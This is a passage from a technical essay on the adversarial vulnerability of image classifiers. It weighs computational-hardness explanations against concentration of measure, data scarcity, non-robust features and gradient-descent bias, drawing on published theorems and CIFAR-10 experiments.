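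Finally, the one-way function has to generate its own examples, and no program generates images with exactly the distribution of real photographs. A related theorem in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) faces the same obstacle. It shows that any task with an attack that fools all defenders of a given size yields a pair of distributions that are far apart but hard to distinguish. Sampling from the pair requires access to the task itself, however, so the theorem does not show that pseudorandom generators follow. A generative model could supply the images instead, but the cryptography would then depend on how hard that model's images are to classify, and they might be easier or harder than real ones.

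### Chance in the constructions, partial success on photographs

On the artificial tasks, efficient learners' accuracy under attack would stay at chance until someone found the key or broke the underlying hardness assumption, and then it would jump.

Networks trained on photographs, by contrast, evidently find a good deal of robust information, and they have found more over time. In 2019, Bubeck and colleagues put the robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 defence below 50%. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) gave the leaderboard record as about 66%, and that record is now 74%.

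There could still be a barrier somewhere between 74% and 100%. But a partial barrier doesn't automatically avoid the argument from surprise, because the inequality above also covers partial success. To avoid concluding that photographs contain cryptography, a defender of the hardness account has to give up either the universal attacker or the claim that the difficulty exceeds every polynomial. There are several ways to build a milder account.

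### Only some images may be hard

An average of 74% could come from a mixture of images that are easy to classify robustly and images on which learners do no better than guessing. Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma (1995) is a precedent for such mixtures in complexity theory. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) explains that if a family of programs can compute a yes-or-no function only moderately well on average, there is a fairly large set of inputs on which a somewhat weaker family can only guess. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) gives the best possible size of this set, which is twice the error rate. An unavoidable error of 20% would thus correspond to guessing on 40% of the inputs, with half the guesses right.

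The lemma applies only loosely here because it concerns functions that no small program can compute. Under the hardness account, a usable robust classifier exists but is infeasible to find.

Blum and colleagues' work on boosting, which combines many mediocre classifiers into a good one, is closer to the case at hand. Suppose a perfectly robust classifier exists, and a learner reaches a robust accuracy above one half on every distribution of examples, including distributions made up mostly of examples it previously got wrong. Earlier boosting methods can then raise its robust accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%.

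If a learner is robust on fewer than half of the examples, boosting requires more of its classifiers. They must be accurate on unaltered examples, and their answers must stay constant within twice the budget on some share β of those examples. For CIFAR-10, that means 16/255 instead of 8/255. The algorithm trains a classifier, finds the examples on which it is not robust, trains another on those, and repeats. It needs ln(2/δ)/β rounds to reach a robust error of δ, so a learner that is robust on 10% of examples within the doubled budget could reach 90% within the ordinary one in about 30 rounds. Blum and colleagues also prove that the doubled budget is necessary. They construct a class of functions for which a learner is robust on half of the examples within the ordinary budget, but no learner does well on the rest.

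So if high robust accuracy is infeasible to learn, efficient learners must fail badly on some reweighting of the same examples. They could succeed on 74% of photographs and still fail on nearly all of a hard minority.

CIFAR-10 does seem to contain such a minority. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the 50,000 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training, then tracked the hardest 10,000 and the easiest 10,000 during adversarial training. The network learned the easy images early, but it began to fit attacked versions of the hard ones only after the training program reduced its step size, 100 passes through the data. Robust accuracy on test images started to fall sharply at the same time. Lee and colleagues conclude that the network memorises the labels of the hard images. Robust accuracy on test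 images rose when they left these images out of training, and the memorisation got worse when attacks were allowed to change the images more.

These results fit the idea of a hard minority of images, but they don't show that the difficulty is computational. Lee and colleagues describe such images as unrepresentative of their class or wrongly labelled. If a picture shows a cat from an angle that appears only twice in the training set, the obvious remedy is more pictures of cats from that angle, and if a picture has the wrong label, more computation won't help.

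### Expensive rather than impossible

A defender of the hardness explanation can also concede that some polynomial-time algorithm learns robust image classifiers, but argue that the polynomial is very large. For a CIFAR-10 image with n = 3,072 values, n² is about nine million, but n¹⁰ is about 7 × 10³⁴, more steps than all the computers in the world could carry out in a thousand years. Both count as feasible in the win-win theorem, so a learning problem that takes n¹⁰ steps would give no one-way function in the usual sense, and the argument from surprise would not apply to it.

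Głuch and colleagues give an example of a gap of this limited kind. In their task, points lie on a circle, and a hidden line through the centre determines each point's label. Half of the examples are unencrypted. The other half are encrypted by a method that lets anyone compute on the encrypted values without decrypting them. In about 1/ε steps, an attacker can locate the line to within an error of ε and send the encryption of a point very close to it. The defender cannot tell that the point is difficult, and can label it reliably only by locating the line far more precisely. That takes on the order of 1/ε² steps, so a defender can resist the attack if it can run for about the square of the attacker's number of steps.

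The attacker in this example may send anything that looks like ordinary data, not just a slightly changed input. Still, the example illustrates how a defender can fail for lack of computing power when the problem is far from impossible. If classifying photographs robustly were hard in this way, robust accuracy would keep rising, but each further point would take a multiple of the computation needed for the last. Slow progress is consistent with this but may be weak evidence for it, because almost any record of slow progress would fit some large polynomial. The claim becomes testable only if its proponents say in advance how fast the required computation should grow. They would also have to argue that the problem itself requires this computation, although researchers can measure only what existing algorithms use.

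### Hard for gradient descent alone

Nearly all image networks learn by gradient descent, so the barrier might apply only to that method. Researchers have proved something similar for small networks. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir showed that gradient descent with tiny steps is biased towards fragile two-layer networks even when robust ones exist. Their result covered only robustness on the training examples and required fairly small training sets.

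*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed both restrictions for data that fall into well-separated clusters. In d dimensions, the clusters lie a distance of order √d apart, and some two-layer network withstands ℓ2 changes of that order on typical test examples. Gradient descent instead converges to a network that classifies new examples accurately but misclassifies them after a much smaller change. The same change works on different examples and against every network trained this way, because it depends only on the arrangement of the clusters.

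These proofs cover only ordinary training, so they don't explain why adversarial training stops at 74%. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied similar clustered data and found that gradient descent reached a robust network once they replaced the ReLU units with a polynomial variant. If changing the units is enough, the problem was an unsuitable design, and this case fits the explanation that researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

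Bubeck and colleagues' statistical-query result would be a stronger basis, since adversarial training also roughly fits the statistical-query model. But the result is unlikely to distinguish gradient descent from other learning methods, because the task they study is probably hard for all of them.

### What a version for photographs would have to claim

Computational hardness could explain the results on CIFAR-10 only if some network of practical size reaches, for example, 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, and the existing images contain enough information to identify it. Every learning algorithm, including ones that don't use gradients, would also have to need steeply more computation as its robust accuracy approached that level. This explanation wouldn't require a universal attacker, performance at chance or running times that grow faster than any polynomial, but without them the theorems would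 no longer support it.

A training method that reached 90% with the same images and about the same computing as today's methods would refute this version. The work on boosting suggests a smaller experiment that could also count against it. Researchers could collect the images on which the best robust networks fail, train a new network on part of that collection, and attack it on the rest. If the new network did well with a practical amount of computing, the supposedly hard images would be learnable. If it did well only after researchers added many more images of the same kind, the obstacle would have been a shortage of data.

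## Evidence on two rivals: no robust classifier exists, or the data are too few

If no robust classifier for photographs exists, or there are too few images to identify one, faster learning algorithms would not help, and computational hardness would not explain why deep networks are vulnerable. Doubts about whether a robust classifier exists come mostly from the geometry of high-dimensional space, and doubts about whether there are enough images come mostly from statistics.

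### Concentration of measure

If paint covers the southern hemisphere of a globe of radius 1 and extends 0.1 beyond the equator, it covers 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, paint applied the same way covers more than 99.99999% of the surface. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so with n coordinates a typical one has a size of about 1/√n, here 0.018. Nearly every point therefore lies very close to the equator, whichever direction is called north. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

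A hemisphere is the mildest case. By a classical theorem, the isoperimetric inequality, any other region that covers at least half of the sphere grows at least as much when extended by the same distance ε. The extended region always covers a share of at least

1 − √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applied this to classifiers. A classifier divides the sphere into one region per class, and at least one region covers no more than half of it. The rest of the sphere then covers at least half, so almost every point in that region is close to a point outside it, whatever the shape of the boundary. If the images of that class are spread fairly evenly over the sphere, nearly all of them are either already misclassified or can be made so by a small change.

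In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. PGD, restricted to moving along the sphere, still found mistakes, on average only 0.18 away from a random starting point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

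They also proved that, for a classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10. Three quite different networks all came close to this limit. Any classifier with the same error rate would also have had adversarial examples, so on this task they were not evidence of a badly shaped boundary.

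But a perfectly robust classifier does exist for the two spheres. As Bubeck and colleagues point out, it only has to measure the distance from the centre. One of Gilmer's networks, which squares its internal sums, learned the perfect solution when given unlimited training points. With a million points, it learned a badly warped boundary, although its errors were too rare to show up in random tests. The theorem limits how robust a classifier can be if it makes any mistakes, and here a shortage of data was enough to leave some.

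### What the theorems assume about images

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so images fill a cube rather than a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues have a similar inequality for the cube, but the vulnerability it implies depends heavily on the norm. Suppose images are pure noise, with each of the 3,072 values equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and two classes each fill half the cube. Against ℓ2 changes of length 0.5, the inequality implies that every classifier fails on at least 79% of the images in one of the classes. Against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, it guarantees failure on only 6%. No proof could raise that figure for all such tasks, because the classes might differ in whether one particular colour value exceeds 0.5. A classifier that reads this value then fails only when the value is within 8/255 of 0.5, which is the case for 6% of images.

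The guarantee also weakens quickly as the images of a class become less spread out. If each class filled only a cube with half the side of the full one, its density would be 2^3072 times that of even noise. Two such classes could occupy opposite corners of the full cube, so the inequality would guarantee nothing for ℓ2 budgets below about 26, and the usual budget is 0.5. Photographs are packed far more tightly than noise, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, but nobody knows their density.

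Shafahi and colleagues argue that vulnerability does not depend on the number of pixels itself. They enlarged images from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale handwritten digits, by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the height and width quadruples the number of dimensions. They proved that it also exactly doubles the ℓ2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier, so the change stays the same relative to the image's ℓ2 norm. CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable than networks for digits enlarged to about the same number of values, even after adversarial training. They attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which would lower the limit on any classifier's robustness. They suspect that the limits for complex images are worse than intuition suggests, but they call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable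 ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker.

One way to get numbers for realistic images is to assume that a generative model produces them. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, considered a model that turns a list z of d random Gaussian numbers into an image. Suppose that moving z by a distance t never moves the image by more than Lt. Gaussian vectors concentrate much as points on a sphere do, so if no class takes up more than half of the images, the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

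1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/2L²).

At η = 2L, this is 83%. A typical image has length about √d after scaling, so the change is relatively small if d is large and L is not.

Fawzi and colleagues then trained a generative model with d = 100 on CIFAR-10 and estimated its smoothness. They found that for a quarter of the images, a change of 10% of the image's length is enough to defeat any classifier. For a uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, whose length is 27.7, that change is 2.8, over five times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The networks they tested failed under much smaller changes, about 0.02% of the image's length for ordinary networks and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. Fawzi and colleagues believe that their estimate of smoothness is conservative and that the true limit is lower, so the result doesn't prove that robustness at that budget is possible. But the limit they calculated is at least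 50 times the change that defeated the networks, so this geometric argument, with the best numbers available to them, doesn't explain the observed weakness.

In this theorem the attacker succeeds whenever the label changes, even if the altered picture really does show something else, so the limit applies to people too. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) object in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that this doesn't explain why attacks fool networks and not people. Other theorems, including Gilmer's, count an attack as successful only if the classifier mislabels the altered picture. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), attacks can still cause high error under these theorems with a vanishing average change per pixel, but only if the data concentrate and the classifier already makes some errors.

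Researchers can try to measure whether real images concentrate. Among all regions that contain at least a share α of the images, they look for the one that contains the smallest share after it is expanded by ε. That share is the lowest robust error that concentration allows a classifier with ordinary error α. Mahloujifar and colleagues introduced such measurements, and *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searches among half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary. Gilmer and colleagues had already constructed one such region for MNIST. It contained 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from a random image, whereas the mistakes of an ordinary network with a similar error rate lay at 1.3. The geometry of MNIST would therefore allow a classifier with a similar error rate whose mistakes lie about five times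 further away.

A region of this kind need not be the error set of any classifier that people could build. The calculation also ignores the labels, so it would not show whether cats and dogs lie close together. Still, concentration seems unlikely to be the main obstacle when the mistakes could be so much further away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

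### Distances between real images

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images of different classes lie within twice the perturbation budget of each other, close enough for an attacker to turn both into the same picture. For every image in four datasets, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label.

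| Dataset | Twice the budget | Closest pair, both in training set | Closest pair, test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.063 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figures leave out three bad examples among 73,257, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. Yang and colleagues found a few similar cases in Restricted ImageNet. In CIFAR-10, the distance between even the closest pair is more than three times what an attacker with the usual budget could bridge.

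They also proved that separation is enough for a robust classifier to exist. If every possible image of one class is at least 2r from every possible image of any other class, a classifier can resist changes of size up to r by giving each input the class of the nearest possible image. An attacker who changes a cat picture by at most r leaves it within r of the cats and at least r from every other class, so the label holds. With the CIFAR-10 distance of 0.212, r would be 0.106, or about 27/255.

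But the measurements cover only the images in the dataset, while the theorem applies to every possible image. In many dimensions, a sample can look well separated even when the underlying classes are not. The noise images from earlier are an example. Among 50,000 of them, even the closest two would be more than 20 apart in ℓ2, much too far for an attacker with a budget of 0.5 to merge them. Yet every classifier fails on at least 79% of one class, because the attacker can reach nearby images of the other class that the sample is too sparse to contain.

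Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect robustness for the whole distribution. They argue that close pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets, and that high robust accuracy on those test sets should therefore be possible. This is right for the test sets, but extending it to new photographs would require knowing how many cat pictures lie within 16/255 of some possible dog picture. People seem to recognise most attacked images, which is better evidence about new photographs than any distance between 60,000 samples.

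### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Even if a robust classifier exists, there may be too few images to single it out. Schmidt and colleagues showed how this can happen with two overlapping Gaussian clouds. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and consists of d numbers:

x = yθ + noise.

Here θ is an unknown vector of length √d, so its entries typically have size 1. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ = c·d^(1/4), where c is a small constant.

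One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. The learner sets w = yx, which equals θ plus noise, and labels a new example x′ by the sign of the sum of wᵢx′ᵢ. The part of this sum that comes from θ has size d. The largest random part has size σ²√d = c²d, which is smaller than d if c is small. Each coordinate is unreliable on its own, but the errors largely cancel in the sum.

They do not cancel for an attacker, who can shift every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction and change the sum by ε·Σ|wᵢ|. Most of w is noise of size σ, so the change is about ε·c·d^(5/4), which is much larger than the signal d when ε is much larger than d^(−1/4). If the learner instead averages n examples, the noise in w shrinks by a factor of √n, and the attacker's gain from it falls below d once n exceeds the order of ε²√d. For a fixed ε, robustness thus requires on the order of √d examples, compared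 with one for accuracy. With d = 3,072, √d is about 55.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learner has a robust error close to one half, however much computation it uses. A few noisy examples give so little information about θ that the best estimate of it has only small entries, so the attacker can subtract this estimate from new examples of one class and add it to examples of the other. This shift works against every learner, because a learner that has seen only the training data cannot tell the two shifted classes apart.

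The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied examples whose coordinates are all +1 or −1 before the attack. A classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding, so one example is again enough for robustness. Adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust accuracy on MNIST, where images are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

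Their experiments with adversarial training showed the pattern expected from a shortage of data. On CIFAR-10, a network classified essentially all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew.

Not all of the extra images need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into a part that measures whether the predicted label stays the same under attack and a part that measures whether it was right to begin with. Training on unlabelled images can reduce the first part, and this improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for Gaussian and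 two-valued data that additional examples can at first widen the difference in test error between adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers. A temporary widening is therefore consistent with too little data being the problem.

### How many examples are enough

Bubeck and colleagues argued against the data explanation with an upper bound. Suppose there is a list F of candidate classifiers, and that for every possible source of data the list contains one with a robust error of at most δ. A learner that wants a robust error of at most δ + δ′ then needs a number of examples of order

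n ≈ (δ + δ′)/δ′² · log|F|.

The learner measures every candidate's robust error on the training examples and picks the candidate with the lowest. The probability that a bad candidate looks good by luck shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, n. An n proportional to log |F|, where |F| is the number of candidates, is therefore enough to rule out all the bad ones. Trying every candidate takes time proportional to |F|, so this learner is useless in practice. Schmidt's Gaussian task has essentially 2^d possible sources, so the bound gives on the order of d examples, more than the √d needed.

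This shows that robust learning takes only polynomially many examples if the classifiers have a description of polynomial length, but that number can still be enormous. If δ and δ′ are both 0.05, the first factor is 0.1/0.0025 = 40. If F contains all networks of one design with 10⁸ weights of 32 bits each, |F| is 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10⁹ and its natural logarithm is 2.2 × 10⁹, so n is about 9 × 10¹⁰ examples. The constant in the proof multiplies this by 4. Even without that constant, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would be enough if each classifier in F could be described in about 1,800 bits.

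Bubeck and colleagues extend the bound to data from generative models. The number of examples then grows roughly with the generative model's number of weights times its number of layers. This number is also polynomial, and it is also large for any model that produces convincing photographs.

The bound of 9 × 10¹⁰ examples is sufficient but may not be necessary, so it doesn't show that 50,000 images are too few. The bound is the same when there is no attacker, yet ordinary networks reach 95% clean accuracy with 50,000 images. Learning evidently exploits some regularity in photographs that a count of weights doesn't capture, and robust learning may be able to do the same. But the theorem can't rule out a shortage of data at the scale of CIFAR-10, because its guarantee requires about two million times as many examples.

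### A task that needs exponentially many examples

Prach and Lampert's *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) revived the data explanation with a much larger gap than Schmidt's. In their task, the first d − 1 coordinates of an example are +1 or −1 at random. A hidden function φ assigns a label to each of the 2^(d−1) possible combinations, and the last coordinate encodes this label as +δ or −δ, where δ is tiny.

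Like the tags in the artificial hard tasks, the last coordinate gives perfect clean accuracy until the attacker erases it. A classifier that computes φ is still perfectly robust, since it can round the other coordinates back to +1 or −1. But φ is chosen at random from all possible functions, so knowing its value at one combination doesn't help predict its value at another. The learner has to guess at every combination that was not in the training data. For any number n of examples, Prach and Lampert choose d large enough to keep average robust accuracy below 51%. With 50,000 examples, d = 23 is enough, because there are then about 4.2 million combinations and the training data contain at most 1.2% of them.

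This result is consistent with Bubeck's upper bound because there are 2^(2^(d−1)) possible functions φ, which makes log|F| exponential in d. For d = 23, the formula with the same error rates gives over 100 million examples. The result also does not contradict the earlier theorem that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case, because without the last coordinate, ordinary learning would be just as hopeless.

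For large d, the robust classifier in this construction is unusable, because nearly all functions φ have no description much shorter than the full table of 2^(d−1) labels, and no computer could store or run them. Of the five answers set out at the beginning, the task therefore fits the one in which robust classifiers exist but are infeasible to run. If only functions with short, fast programs are allowed, log|F| becomes polynomial and Bubeck's bound guarantees that a moderate number of examples is enough. Finding the right program can still take too long, and when φ is a pseudorandom function with a secret key, the task is one of the hard tasks of Degwekar and colleagues. A need for exponentially many examples is therefore not a plausible explanation for vulnerability on photographs if a network of practical size can classify them robustly. It remains quite plausible that robustness requires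 a few hundred times more images than CIFAR-10 contains.

Prach and Lampert also prove that if a classifier is robust within an ℓ∞ distance δ, then 37·⌈1/δ⌉^d examples, where d is the input dimension, are enough for nearest-neighbour classification to reach 99% robust accuracy within δ/2. For CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, and a final budget of 8/255, that is more than 10^3700 images. Real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, and Prach and Lampert estimate an effective dimension of about 28 from the distances between CIFAR-10 images. Even so, they calculate that it would take at least 10³¹ images to bring typical nearest neighbours to an ℓ2 distance close to 1. Learning a robust classifier from a realistic number of images therefore requires a method that generalises better than nearest-neighbour classification.

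### The same tests on CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 to test whether the amount of data limits robustness on real images. They used 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than the input does. This makes it possible to prove for individual images that no change within a fixed budget alters the predicted label. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that are classified correctly and have such a proof, so it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. The budget was an ℓ2 length of 36/255, or about 0.14, much smaller than the usual 0.5.

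Each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy by about five percentage points, even though the total amount of training stayed the same. Longer training on a fixed set of images helped much less, and the benefit faded. With all 50,000 images, the networks reached about 62%. At five points per doubling, reaching 90% would take nearly six more doublings, or some 2.4 million images, and probably more, because the gains must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. Prach and Lampert found that accuracy kept improving with synthetic images, though the gains eventually faded for networks of fixed size.

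The networks' size and design did not seem to be the obstacle. The same kind of network could fit the whole training set robustly, and one design reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy, depending only on the training loss.

Prach and Lampert then looked for a counterpart of the tiny last coordinate in the images. They used principal component analysis, which re-expresses the images in 3,072 new directions, ordered by how much the images vary along each. They kept only some of these directions and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on the reduced data.

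| Directions kept | Share of variance | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| all | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The last 2,560 directions contain only 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network can classify 85% of test images correctly from them alone. The robust network gains nothing from them because a small change can erase what they contain. In the fourth row, CIFAR-10 closely resembles the artificial task. It combines large features that barely generalise with tiny ones that generalise well, and clean accuracy is high while robust accuracy is poor.

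In the second row, the first 512 directions are enough for nearly all of the robust accuracy and for 91% clean accuracy. The comparison therefore fails on this point, because photographs contain a good deal of robust information that feasible learners find, while the artificial task has none that a learner could generalise from.

The steady gain in robustness from more images is evidence for the data explanation and against the hardness account. But the curves measure how much data these training methods need. A learner with unlimited time might reach the same robustness with far fewer images, as the exhaustive search in Bubeck's theorem does on the artificial hard tasks. Feasible methods could then be using extra images to make up for a search that would take too long to run, which would produce the same curves.

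## Evidence that features, architecture or ordinary training cause the vulnerability

Prach and Lampert found that an ordinary network can correctly classify 85% of CIFAR-10 test images from patterns that make up only 2% of the variation between images. If ordinary training relies on such patterns, an attacker can change a network's answer by overwriting them. Other explanations attribute the vulnerability to gradient descent, network design or limited network size. All of these explanations address why an ordinary network's robust accuracy falls to 0%. They are alternatives to the hardness account only if they also explain why networks trained to resist attacks still lose about 20 points of accuracy.

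### Faint patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary networks are fragile because they learn patterns that really do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. A feature, in their terms, is any function f that turns an image into a number. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f averages zero over the data. The feature is useful if

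E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

which means that it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this condition. Ordinary training rewards features only for predicting the label, so a network will use a faint texture as readily as an ear or a tail.

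To test this, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each training image x, they started from a different, randomly chosen training image and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's second-to-last layer produced almost the same output as it did for x. They gave the adjusted image x's label. This image contained the features of x that the robust network used, while anything left over from the starting image was unrelated to the label. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and attacked it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

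| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95% | 4% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 91% | 82% | 71% |
| Ordinary, images built with the robust network | 85% | 48% | 22% |
| Ordinary, images built with the ordinary network | 88% | 1% | 0% |

Ordinary training can therefore produce a partly robust network if the images contain mostly robust features. But this doesn't show that robust learning is easy, because the images were made using a network already trained to be robust. Similarly, in the artificial hard tasks, someone who had the key could create training examples that reveal it.

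Another experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough on their own for classification. Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to change each training image, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until an ordinary network assigned it to some target class. They then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks almost entirely mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

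When they chose the targets at random, the new network classified 63% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. They also ran a version in which the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer". A network that learned from what people see in these pictures would call cats deer and get nearly everything wrong, but the new network still classified 44% of the test images correctly. When they used an adversarially trained network to guide the changes instead, accuracy fell to 6%, and the new network assigned 66% of the test images to the next class in the list. The changes that fool an ordinary network therefore contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

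Attacks often carry over from one ordinary network to another because networks trained on similar images learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images with shifted labels. The better a design learned from them, the more often attacks on the original ResNet-50 also fooled an ordinary network of that design.

Non-robust features and computational hardness are compatible explanations. Bubeck's artificial task has both, since its tag is itself a non-robust feature, as Ilyas and colleagues point out. The experiments on features explain only why ordinary training fails. In a two-dimensional example by Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary training picks up a fragile feature, but adversarial training finds a perfectly accurate and robust classifier. Non-robust features may also worsen a shortage of data, because a network that has to ignore them gets less information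 from each image.

### Whether the patterns belong to the photographs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that Ilyas and colleagues had tested usefulness only for networks that learn from labels. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 as Ilyas and colleagues had, then trained networks on them without labels in three ways: to respond similarly to altered copies of the same image, to fill in hidden patches, or to remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same training method reached with the original images.

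The worst-case ratio across these methods and ordinary supervised training was 0.79 for the robust images but only 0.31 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the ratios were 0.67 and 0.13. Attacks transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

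This narrows the claim without refuting it. A network trained to fill in hidden patches can do well while ignoring patterns that hardly affect the colour values, even if those patterns predict the label well. And Prach and Lampert took their faint patterns directly from the photographs, without using a network to select them. So the patterns seem to be in the data, but whether a network learns them depends on its training task.

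Their robustness results are more damaging. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a network trained on the robust images kept 19% accuracy, similar to the 22% in the original experiment. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual one, accuracy was 12% in one test. The worst of the networks trained on robust images with the four methods kept 0.2%. Removing non-robust features from the training images is therefore not enough to make a network robust, so something else must contribute to its fragility.

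Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes. They cite adversarial examples that the computer scientist Preetum Nakkiran built. These examples don't carry over to other networks, and a new network can't learn to classify from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights.

### Why gradient descent settles on a fragile network

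Photographs also contain robust features, and ordinary training could in principle settle on those. The theorems mentioned earlier, in which gradient descent misses a robust two-layer network, suggest why it might not. Their proofs start from a preference of gradient descent for small weights. Suppose a two-layer ReLU network already classifies all its training examples correctly, and gradient descent continues with tiny steps on a standard loss. The weights then grow without limit, but their proportions approach those of a candidate solution to this problem:

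minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

θ is the list of all the network's weights, and the sign of its output N(x) gives the class. The candidate satisfies the usual first-order conditions for a minimum, but it may not be the true minimum.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir prove in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that all such candidates are fragile if the training examples are nearly at right angles to each other and there are not too many of them. A calculation shows how small weights can conflict with robustness. It uses 1,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, exactly at right angles to each other, each of length √3072 ≈ 55, with half in each class.

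One network that classifies all 1,000 examples correctly has a separate unit for each example, which switches on only near that example. By the paper's bound, no change of ℓ2 length below √3072/4, or about 14, alters its answer on any of them. Another network needs only two units, one that responds to the sum of the examples in class +1 and one that responds to the sum of those in class −1. To fool it on an example from class +1, an attacker subtracts about a thousandth of every example in class +1 and adds about a thousandth of every one in class −1. The effects add up, so a change of length 1.8 is enough.

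When the weights are scaled to be as small as the constraints allow, their squares sum to about 1.6 in the fragile two-unit network and about 2,000 in the robust one. A preference for small weights therefore favours the fragile network.

The theorem gives an attack of the same form, using a single change with a length of order √(d/m) for m training examples in d dimensions. Adding or subtracting this change, depending on the class, flips the network's label for every training example, however many units the network has. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that it also flipped nearly all the labels when there were many more training examples than dimensions, a case the theorem does not cover.

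Frei and colleagues' version for clustered data requires the cluster centres to be nearly at right angles to each other. In d dimensions, the number of clusters can be of order √d, up to logarithmic factors, even if each cluster is about as wide as the distance from its centre to the origin. A training set with slightly more examples than there are clusters is enough for high clean accuracy.

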